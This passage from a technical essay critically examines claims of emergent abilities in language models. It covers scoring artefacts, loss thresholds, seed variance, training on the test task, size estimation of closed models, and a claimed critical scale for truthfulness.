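Wei and colleagues also pointed out that a strict scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump, though they thought this explanation was incomplete. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the point into a general objection. The models in that exchange are long obsolete, but the objection applies to any benchmark, and the textbook chapter on the subject in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested.

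### What exact-match scoring does to a smooth curve

Exact-match scoring gives an answer 1 point if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the average score is pⁿ. For ten tokens, the score is 0.001 at p = 0.50, 0.11 at p = 0.80, 0.35 at p = 0.90, 0.60 at p = 0.95 and 0.90 at p = 0.99. A model family whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.99 therefore seems to make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

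To see how the score depends on the parameter count P, suppose that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of P. Then

−ln p = (P₁/P)^a and score = exp(−n(P₁/P)^a),

where P₁ is the parameter count at which the loss is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula in slightly different notation. With a = 1 and P₁ = 1 billion, it gives:

| Parameters | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
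|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 10 billion | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 100 billion | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Each column repeats the one to its left, one row lower. In general, an answer n times as long needs n^(1/a) times as many parameters for the same score, so the curve shifts along the logarithmic axis without changing shape. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 22^(1/a) times as many parameters at every answer length. If answer length is taken as the system size, this is the null model with curves of fixed width.

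Plotting the score against p instead of log P changes the result. With ten tokens, the score rises from 10% to 90% between p = 0.79 and p = 0.99, and with a hundred, between 0.977 and 0.999. The width of this rise shrinks as 1/n, and curves for long answers collapse onto a single curve when plotted against n(1 − p), even though the tokens, like the independent voters, don't influence each other. A score that rises more sharply for longer answers is therefore weak evidence of a transition when the control parameter is closely related to the accuracy of a single step.

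Exact-match scoring makes GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition look more abrupt, but something specific to addition also improved quickly. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, for which the formula gives an exponent of a = 0.93, whatever n is. If the answer consists of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit still rose from 43% to 93%. The loss on the digits fell by a factor of 11, whereas the general scaling law, with an exponent of 0.076, predicts a fall of only 18% over the same range.

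### Testing the objection with answers of different lengths

In this model, the logarithm of the score is proportional to n. One can test this on a single language model, even if its parameter count is secret, as it is for many commercial models, by giving it the same task with answers of several lengths. A language model that scores 0.80 on one-digit answers should score about 0.33 on five-digit ones. A steeper decline suggests that each digit gets harder in longer problems. If the score stays at 0.80 for all lengths, the digits in an answer are all right or all wrong together, so they are not independent and the scoring rule can't be what makes the curve jump.

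Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size. But they tested no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the data can't rule out a sharp change in that range.

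They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. The table shows why this takes so many questions. A model with a true score of 0.00005 needs about 20,000 questions to get one right on average. On a test of 1,000 questions, it has a 95% chance of scoring zero, so a flat stretch at zero may only mean that the test was too short.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. If that option's probability rises smoothly from 0.24 to 0.26 and overtakes the others, the grade for that question jumps from 0 to 1. The average over many questions jumps only if the correct option overtakes the others on many of them at about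 the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small image-processing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, and got a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images. This shows that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the published ones. They acknowledge that language models may still have genuine emergent abilities, and that the tokens of an answer are not independent.

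### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* with models they had trained themselves. They plotted benchmark results against pre-training loss instead of parameter count. Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. In their main experiment, they trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested versions saved during training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

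Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score, where lower is better, sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The bend at 2.2 remained under both measures.

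The Brier score had been improving before the bend, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though it has learned no more about the questions than the first. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They suspect that the plots in which Schaeffer and colleagues made LaMDA's jumps disappear have the same problem, because by their reckoning only the largest model in those plots beat chance.

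This is a good reply to the claim that continuous scores always remove the jump, but it covers only the two multiple-choice exams. The mathematics problems still had exact-match scoring, and since they take several steps to solve, the pⁿ calculation could account for their flat stretch.

A bend in the data also doesn't establish a singularity. Du and colleagues define an emergent ability with a formula that is exactly zero above a threshold loss and positive below it, so they assume a sharp corner. The smooth function w ln(1 + exp((2.2 − L)/w)), where L is the loss and w sets the width of the bend, looks almost the same when w is small. Suppose accuracy rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 of loss below the bend. With w = 0.01, the smooth and sharp curves never differ by more than 0.7 points. The standard error on the 1,346 C-Eval questions is 1.2 points, so the test can't distinguish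 the two curves.

Du and colleagues also did not vary a system size to see whether the bend sharpens. The closest equivalent in their data is parameter count, and the curves for 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters coincide. This supports their claim that loss predicts performance, but it also means the bend did not visibly sharpen over a twentyfold range of model sizes.

Their result does undermine the idea of a critical parameter count. The loss depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold if it trains for longer. Du and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, which outperformed GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU.

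Commercial models are hard to plot by pre-training loss because providers rarely publish it, and values from different training texts or tokenizers are not comparable. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size. This measurement requires access to token probabilities.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that emergence is a property of the whole network that no one can derive from its individual neurons, and that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss this. Language models may have such properties, but that would not establish whether any curve has a critical point.

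### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random parameter values and uses the training examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Plots of performance against parameter count usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in the seed.

| Task | Models | Runs per setting |
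|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | small transformers with 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 units of width | 200 |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on up to 30 | small transformers with 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 units of width | 250 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, partly reset and retrained | 80 (20 for some data mixes) |
| Turning English statements into questions | small transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |

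At many model sizes, the runs on the addition task fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy at a particular size. The average changed more gradually, and so did the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy, apart from a sudden rise between two and three layers.

The other tasks also produced two clusters. In the question task, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned a simpler but wrong rule about which verb to move. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as width increased. The successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the share of successful runs.

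Training many large models from scratch for MMLU would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU-style questions. With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's runs formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The runs near 0% had failed to learn the required answer format. On the same mixture, every run of the larger model scored at about the guessing level or higher.

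These clusters also appear with a continuous score, so they are not an artefact of strict scoring. On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the loss on the worst token of each answer. (An average over all tokens can hide a rare error that makes the whole answer wrong.) For the smaller Qwen model, the distribution of the loss on MMLU also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001. The distribution of the ordinary training loss had only one peak.

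Such clusters can easily look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 0.9 and failed runs 0.1, and that the probability of success at five model sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 0.18 through 0.50 to 0.82. Someone who trains one model per size sees only scores of 0.1 and 0.9. There is a 57% chance that these scores show a single clean jump, with failures at all smaller sizes and successes at all larger ones, and the size at which it occurs is largely a matter of luck. In another 41% of cases the score falls at least once as size increases, and in the remaining 2% all five scores are the same.

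Two clusters could also be a sign of a discontinuous transition, at which a magnet can be in either of two states. But Zhao and colleagues varied the parameter count, not a system size, so their data can't show whether the range in which both outcomes occur narrows as the system grows. They interpret the sudden appearance of the successful cluster, at three layers or two units of width, as the minimum capacity for the addition task. But going from two layers to three increases the depth by 50% with no model in between, so a steep but smooth change would look just as sudden.

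In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the same randomness in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training stages. They used five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Every model with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, one of the tasks tested, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied from seed to seed.

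The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved stages of training, so strict scoring can't explain this jump either. Between the same two stages, several attention heads (components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on) changed from a nearly uniform pattern to a useful one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the earlier of the two stages, the ability largely appeared there too. Later stages were saved 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have taken up to 1,000 steps.

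Researchers can't repeat these experiments on deployed models, because a provider typically releases only one training run per size. Asking the same model a thousand times measures the randomness of its answers, not of its training. The studies above also used small or partly reset models, so it is unknown how much the largest models would vary between runs. A jump across three or four commercial models is therefore not enough to tell a critical size from a lucky seed.

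### Training on the test task

Models also differ in how much their training resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". Practising on other multiple-choice questions counts. This differs from cheating because the model need not have seen any of the test questions.

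One study compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the difference between old and new models disappeared. When they compared older models with and without the extra training, they found a similar gap.

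The same treatment moved the point of emergence to lower compute. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² operations, the level of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of the 410-million-parameter model. A linear fit to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 95% after it.

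A threshold that moves can still mark a phase transition, since the critical temperature of a magnet also depends on how strongly its spins interact. But it means that neither 10²² operations nor 7 billion parameters is a constant of language models. If a straight line explains 95% of the variation, any jump within the range of sizes tested is likely to be small.

In agreement with Du and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the sharp improvement on MMLU between 10²² and 10²³ operations remained when they used the Brier score. The curve became smoother when they changed the form of the question. The usual format lists four options and asks for a letter. In the alternative, called cloze, the model never sees the list, and its answer is the option text to which it gives the highest probability. The cloze format also removed the advantage of the newer models. When the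 researchers rewrote two other benchmarks in the letter format, the newer models gained an advantage that they had not had before.

The jump on MMLU seems to come largely from learning to answer multiple-choice questions, which fits the cluster of Qwen runs that failed on format. However, Du and colleagues found that RACE, a reading test they gave in a similar multiple-choice format, improved smoothly from the start, and they attribute the late rise on MMLU to its difficulty. Format and difficulty may both contribute.

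In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) later recommended equal preparation as a default part of benchmarking. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) point out that the result depends on the preparation. When they trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from different sources, its accuracy on one benchmark varied by more than 16 percentage points.

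Their alternative trains the model on only one example with a known answer, then on the benchmark questions themselves, with the model's own majority answer as the target. Before this training, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the original by 27 points on average across mathematics tests. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although a version that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead. All these versions are the same size, so the result concerns comparisons between models and not emergence itself. But a 27-point gap due to familiarity with the task would easily be mistaken for a jump if it fell between two model sizes.

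Preparing models equally requires changing their parameters, which users of a commercial interface usually can't do. The nearest substitute is to put the same worked examples in every prompt, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider a much weaker form of preparation. Asking the same question in more than one format also helps, because a jump that appears only when the model has to answer with a letter is an effect of the format.

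### Continuous scores without token probabilities

The loss on the correct answer, the probability of the correct option and the cloze format all need token probabilities, which many providers hide. But several continuous scores need only the text of the model's answer.

For answers with several parts, one can count errors. Token edit distance works on plain text, but providers split numbers into tokens differently, so it is better to count digits or characters. As with the Brier score, the result should be compared with a baseline. A random five-digit number has about 4.5 wrong digits on average and an empty answer has 5 missing ones, so a model can reduce its error by half a digit on average by learning to write five digits, without learning any arithmetic. One can also measure the size of the error for numerical questions, or count the correct steps for long problems.

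If probabilities are unavailable and an answer has only one part, the share of correct answers in k independent runs can be used to estimate the probability p of a correct answer. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k), or 0.05 for k = 100 and p = 0.5. This method works for models that reason at length before they answer, where the probability of the final token alone would be misleading because it depends on the preceding reasoning. All models must be run with the same sampling settings, since these settings change the probabilities.

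The Brier score is also recoverable from repeated runs. It equals

1 − 2 × (probability of the correct option) + (sum of the squared probabilities of all options).

The last term is the probability that two independent runs give the same answer, so one can estimate it as the share of pairs of runs that agree. Inserting the observed share of each answer into the formula makes the score too high. With ten runs, a model that guesses evenly among four options would score 0.825 on average instead of 0.75, which would make it look worse than chance.

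These scores can show whether a jump persists under a different scoring rule, but not whether it would persist with a different training seed. A claim based on exact match alone should at least hold under another scoring rule.

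## Placing models from different providers on one size axis

Testing for a critical parameter count requires knowing how many parameters each model has. The leading providers do not publish this number, so anyone who includes their models has to estimate it. Errors in the estimates change how abrupt a transition looks.

Even a published size can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, so whether it falls above or below a threshold between those numbers depends on which count is used. Models of equal size also differ in their training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that extra training on the test task can make scores start rising at a much smaller model size.

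### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the number of obscure facts they can recall. A model has to store a fact like the founding year of a provincial university, because it can't work it out the way it can work out a sum. Earlier experiments put the storage capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model that knows many such facts can't be very small.

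The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Of these, 557 come from the Wikidata database and 401 from GPT-5. Another 345 ask for the field of a named computer scientist and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li sorted the questions with six "landmark" models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, or to the seventh tier if none does. Another model grades the answers. A model's accuracy A is the average of its seven tier scores.

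Li then fitted a straight line to the results of 93 open-weight models from 19 vendors, whose sizes N range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant.

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and the line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). To estimate the size of a closed model, one measures its accuracy A and solves the equation for N. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extended a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were larger, with Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron estimated at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

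A threefold error is compatible with an R² of 0.91 because R² measures the errors relative to the spread of the whole sample, which covers four powers of ten. Someone looking for a threshold needs to know which models lie just below it and which just above, and a high R² is little help with that.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted accuracy better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. This makes sense for stored facts, since any expert may hold them. Reasoning may not depend on the total count in the same way, so a claimed threshold in reasoning should be checked against both counts.

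The estimates also depend on behaviour unrelated to size. Refusals count as not knowing the answer, and the estimates for successive Claude Opus models fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this decline to more frequent refusals. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its accuracy by 17.3 points and its estimated size twelvefold, although its parameters were the same.

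### The critique and the revision

The first version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two main problems. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but its code raised any negative tier score to zero, though the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more often, and so flattened the line relating accuracy to size. With a flatter line, the same high accuracy corresponds to a larger model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers or places share a name.

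After Benjamin and Lawrence corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and do not present the new figure as the true size. Three results held up in their checks: recall grows with the logarithm of size, it has not improved over time at a fixed size, and total parameters predict it better than active ones. They add that this last difference is smaller than it appears from the R² values, because the active counts in the sample cluster between about 10 and 40 billion. The median error in estimated size was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

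Li agreed with much of this. In a comment under the post, he listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion depending on the scoring rule and calibration sample, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. He said he had chosen the scoring rule with the aim of getting a high R² on open models. But Benjamin and Lawrence had also tried a smaller penalty, which fitted the open models slightly better than the paper's rule and gave sizes for the closed ones that seemed quite low to them. A good fit to open models therefore doesn't show which estimate is right.

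The revised paper removes the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also drops 89 faulty questions and reports intervals instead of single numbers. Its size estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This is an extrapolation, since only two calibration points lie above 1 trillion, and the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the scoring rule. Li's forum comment gave an estimate of 7.6 trillion using the same no-penalty rule. Removing the faulty questions can't explain the difference, since Li says this changed the estimates by less than 5%.

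### What a threefold error does to a step

Suppose that an ability really does appear in a perfect step, so that every model above a certain size has it and no smaller model does. Suppose also that the errors in estimated size follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. A 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way is log₁₀ 3 = 0.48 decades (powers of ten), and dividing by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.29 decades. Plotted against estimated size, the share of models with the ability rises from 10% to 90% over 2.56 standard deviations. This is 0.74 decades, or a factor of about 5.5 in size. (Li's exact figure of 3.2 gives 6.1.)

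If the true rise is gradual and also follows a bell curve, the two widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| True 10–90% range, as a factor in size | Apparent range |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect step) | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 136 |

The first three rows would be very hard to tell apart with a few dozen models. Adding more models makes the curve smoother but no steeper.

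The error also interferes with finite-size scaling. Suppose parameter count is the control parameter, text length is the system size, and the true width shrinks from 2 decades to 0.63 and then 0.2 as the texts grow to 10 and 100 times their original length. The true width then scales as length to the power −0.5. The apparent widths are 2.13, 0.98 and 0.77 decades, and a straight-line fit of log width against log length gives an exponent of only −0.22. Real sharpening would therefore seem to stall, as it does at a crossover.

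These calculations treat the errors of different models as independent. If one provider trains all its models to refuse more often, their errors are correlated, because all of them shift left on the size axis. If those models also share some ability, the shift can produce an apparent step where there is none.

### Other axes

The usual alternative is to infer size from the price and speed of a commercial API. Li puts the uncertainty of this method at a factor of two or more, because the result depends on the hardware, the number of requests the provider processes together and the numerical precision it uses. If a factor of two is the 90% interval, a perfectly sharp step would appear spread over a factor of 2.9 in size. That is an improvement. However, the computation per token in a mixture-of-experts model depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so price and factual recall may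 give different sizes without either being wrong.

Models can also be compared by capability instead of parameter count. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any themselves. They replaced size with a few combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. Closed models can be placed on this capability axis, which can also help predict one score from others.

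However, this axis measures capability, which can change while size stays fixed. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among open models of the same size, while the trend in factual recall was indistinguishable from zero. A threshold on a capability axis therefore means that one ability appears once others reach a certain level, not that it appears at a critical parameter count.

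The axis must also be built without the tested benchmark or any closely related ones. Even when benchmarks are unrelated, each score correlates with their average because it is part of that average. If the scores vary equally, the correlation is 0.71 with two benchmarks and 0.35 with eight. Including the tested score can also obscure a real jump. If one of four averaged scores jumps by 80 points, the axis moves by 20 points at the same place, which makes the jump look more gradual.

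Li's own axis has this problem. Li uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to select the questions in the sixth tier, so it scores about 90% there by construction. The first version of the paper estimated the model's size at 41 trillion parameters, and the revision gives no estimate. Sorting questions this way also makes each tier's accuracy likely to rise around the size of its landmark model, so those rises are not evidence of critical sizes for knowledge.

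### Ladders and pooled samples

Researchers can avoid estimating model sizes by using a ladder, a set of open models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe. The Pythia family is the standard example, with eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But a ladder has few sizes, and its largest model is usually far smaller than the leading models. If each size was trained only once, researchers also can't distinguish an effect of size from chance variation between random seeds.

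Pooling many families gives more models, but it mixes the effect of size with differences in training recipe. If each family's score jumps abruptly at a different size, the pooled curve rises gradually. If most of the small models come from old families and most of the large ones from new families, a difference between generations can look like a threshold in size. Two scores can also be positively correlated in the pooled sample but negatively correlated within every family, because some families are better on both. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

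### A claimed critical scale for truthfulness

All of these issues arise in Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, which reports a critical size at which reasoning and truthfulness stop trading off. The paper covers 63 base models (models that have had only pre-training) from 16 families. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, serves as the measure of reasoning. TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions, serves as the measure of truthfulness. For each pair of neighbouring sizes within a family, Amin computes

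γ = (change in TruthfulQA) / (change in HellaSwag).

A negative γ means that truthfulness falls as reasoning improves. The critical scale N_c is the size at which γ crosses zero, and it differs between families:

| Family | Models | N_c (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 (95% interval 2.9 to 13.4) |
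| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi, Qwen3 | 4 and 5 | none found |

The thresholds differ by a factor of almost 60, so there is no universal critical size. Amin agrees and attributes the differences to architecture and training data. In families without a sign change, such as Phi and Qwen3, Amin places the threshold at or below the size of the smallest model. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Amin writes that finding no sign change in a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters would weaken the claim, but the threshold could always lie below the smallest model in that family too.

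If HellaSwag rises steadily with size, γ crosses zero where TruthfulQA stops falling and starts to rise. N_c is then the size at the bottom of a U-shaped curve. Any smooth U-shaped curve has a minimum, with no singularity there. The proposed formula, in which γ is proportional to log₁₀(N/N_c), also passes smoothly through zero. Amin acknowledges that earlier studies had found the U-shaped curve and presents its explanation and the means of shifting it as the new contribution.

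Amin is inconsistent about how abrupt the change is. The paper calls it a sharp transition, and a popular account, *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature*, compares it to water freezing. But the project's dashboard, *CAPE*, describes it as a "crossover, not sharp transition". One of the curves fitted there goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over a roughly 160-fold increase in model size (2.2 decades), nearly the whole range of the Pythia family. The same curve crosses zero at 10.6 billion parameters, while a straight-line fit on the dashboard crosses at 2.3 billion.

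The terms borrowed from physics don't supply the missing evidence. The dashboard defines a susceptibility as 1/|γ| and lists it as diverging at N_c, but the reciprocal of any quantity that passes through zero diverges. The paper also proposes that the intervention needed to remove the trade-off grows as (N_c − N)^(3/2). Amin takes this exponent from mean-field theory, the type of approximation that solves the Curie-Weiss magnet, and calls it provisional. The paper's example values are 60% of the data curation used for the Phi models at 1 billion parameters and 5% at 3 billion. These are the values the formula gives for N_c = 3.5 billion, so they aren't measurements of the exponent. The analysis also has no quantity that serves as the system size.

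Amin reports a correlation of −0.989 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores across all eight Pythia models, including the two above the supposed threshold, which have 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. If TruthfulQA had recovered in those two, the correlation should be weaker. For example, if the HellaSwag scores were evenly spaced and TruthfulQA fell by one point at each of the first five steps, then rose by one point at each of the last two, the correlation would be −0.80. Closer spacing at the top would bring it nearer to −1, but −0.989 allows only a small reversal. The upper end of the interval for N_c, 13.4 billion, is also larger than the largest Pythia model, so the data are compatible with no reversal within the family.

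The small p-value (below 10⁻⁵) adds little evidence because its calculation assumes eight independent observations, whereas any two scores that change steadily with model size will correlate strongly across a series of models. The OPT results have a different inconsistency: the threshold of 0.12 billion parameters is the size of the smallest OPT model, so both scores should rise at every step and their correlation should be positive, but Amin reports −0.428.

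TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 31% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.3 points, or less if the two models tend to get the same questions right. γ is this difference divided by the change in HellaSwag, so its error is large when that change is small. If HellaSwag rises by 3 points, the standard error of γ can reach 0.8, and its sign may be due to chance.

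Amin's main independent confirmation is OLMo, a family of models from the research institute AI2. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points and its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%, so the ratio γ is 0.000. The error in γ can reach 0.16, which is larger than the ±0.1 that the paper counts as the transition zone. Amin also assigns this γ to the 1-billion model, but it describes the whole step from 1 to 7 billion, during which truthfulness could have fallen and recovered.

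OLMo's scores also can't confirm the formula for the boundary between the two regimes, because Amin used them to set the formula's one free constant. Amin reports that, with the constant set this way, the formula gave the right sign of γ in 15 of 18 steps in the OPT, BLOOM and Cerebras families. This is better than guessing, but on a U-shaped curve any rule that separates weak models from strong ones would do fairly well.

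The paper contrasts the −0.989 within Pythia with correlations above +0.78 among large models from several families. These are different kinds of correlation, since in the pooled sample both scores can be high simply because a family is well trained. The dashboard gives a fairer comparison, with families pooled on both sides of the threshold. The correlation is −0.53 below the threshold and +0.91 above it, and the lower one stays negative whichever family Amin leaves out. However, the paper's method assigns models to the two regimes by the sign of γ, which builds part of the contrast into the comparison. Sorting them by a size fixed in advance would avoid this.

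**Width normalisation.** Amin also divides both scores by the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This turns the correlation positive in all five families tested, from −0.989 to +0.963 in Pythia, and Amin concludes that the trade-off comes from narrow models having too little room at their output. But dividing by a growing width would make almost any pair of benchmark scores fall together. For example, if HellaSwag rises from 30 to 60 and TruthfulQA falls from 25 to 20 while the width grows tenfold, the divided scores fall from 30 to 6 and from 25 to 2, taking the initial width as 1.

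Amin concedes that the division can produce a spurious correlation and points to a separate measurement inside the models. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity between the internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness prompts dropped from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. Amin argues that Simpson's paradox can't explain this result because it came from identical prompts within one model. That is a fair reply, but this similarity, which the paper also calls "coupling", stayed positive throughout, and its drop doesn't show that truthfulness scores fall as reasoning improves. The paper also treats this model as being at N_c, although the interval for Pythia starts at 2.9 billion.

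The best evidence for Amin's approach is that equations fitted to Pythia, describing how five benchmark scores change with log N, predicted the scores of three Llama-2 models with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for the best polynomial. This suggests that benchmark scores are related in similar ways across families. The fitting procedure discarded all the nonlinear terms, leaving linear equations with constant coefficients, which have smooth solutions. Their success therefore favours a crossover over a singular change.

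### The extension to frontier models

A companion paper, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), reports that the cooperative regime extends to 34 recent models from 10 labs, with a correlation of +0.72. The two benchmarks are now GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix. Neither measures truthfulness. Amin argues that the method applies to any pair of abilities, but *Lying Is Just a Phase* reports that pairs without TruthfulQA correlate positively at nearly every size, including below N_c. A positive correlation between coding and science is therefore expected with or without a threshold.

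The models date from 2024 to 2026, when both scores rose quickly, and a shared trend over time also produces a positive correlation. Most of the scores come from the labs themselves, which Amin lists as a limitation.

Ratios between successive releases are even less reliable here than on the ladders. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the dashboard shows a gain of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and a loss of 3.9 on GPQA Diamond, which gives γ = −4.33, and it presents this as a return to the trade-off. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the gain is four or five tasks. If GPT-5.4 had instead solved a few fewer tasks than GPT-5.1, γ would have been positive, even though both scores would have fallen.

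The table of 34 models has no column for parameter count, yet the paper places a further transition at about 114 billion parameters. Estimating the sizes of proprietary models would not help much with the original claim, because the thresholds for truthfulness lie between 0.12 and 7 billion parameters and Li's smallest estimate for any proprietary model is about 9 billion. Testing those thresholds requires families of open models with more sizes around the bottom of the U, several training runs at each size and the same two benchmarks throughout.

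## Sampling settings, prompt wording and changes in the served model

The measured curve also depends on how the model samples tokens, how the prompt is worded and which version of the model the provider is running that day. Any of these can flatten a real transition or create a false one. Providers have withdrawn several sampling settings, so some experiments are no longer possible on the leading models.

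### What the interfaces allow

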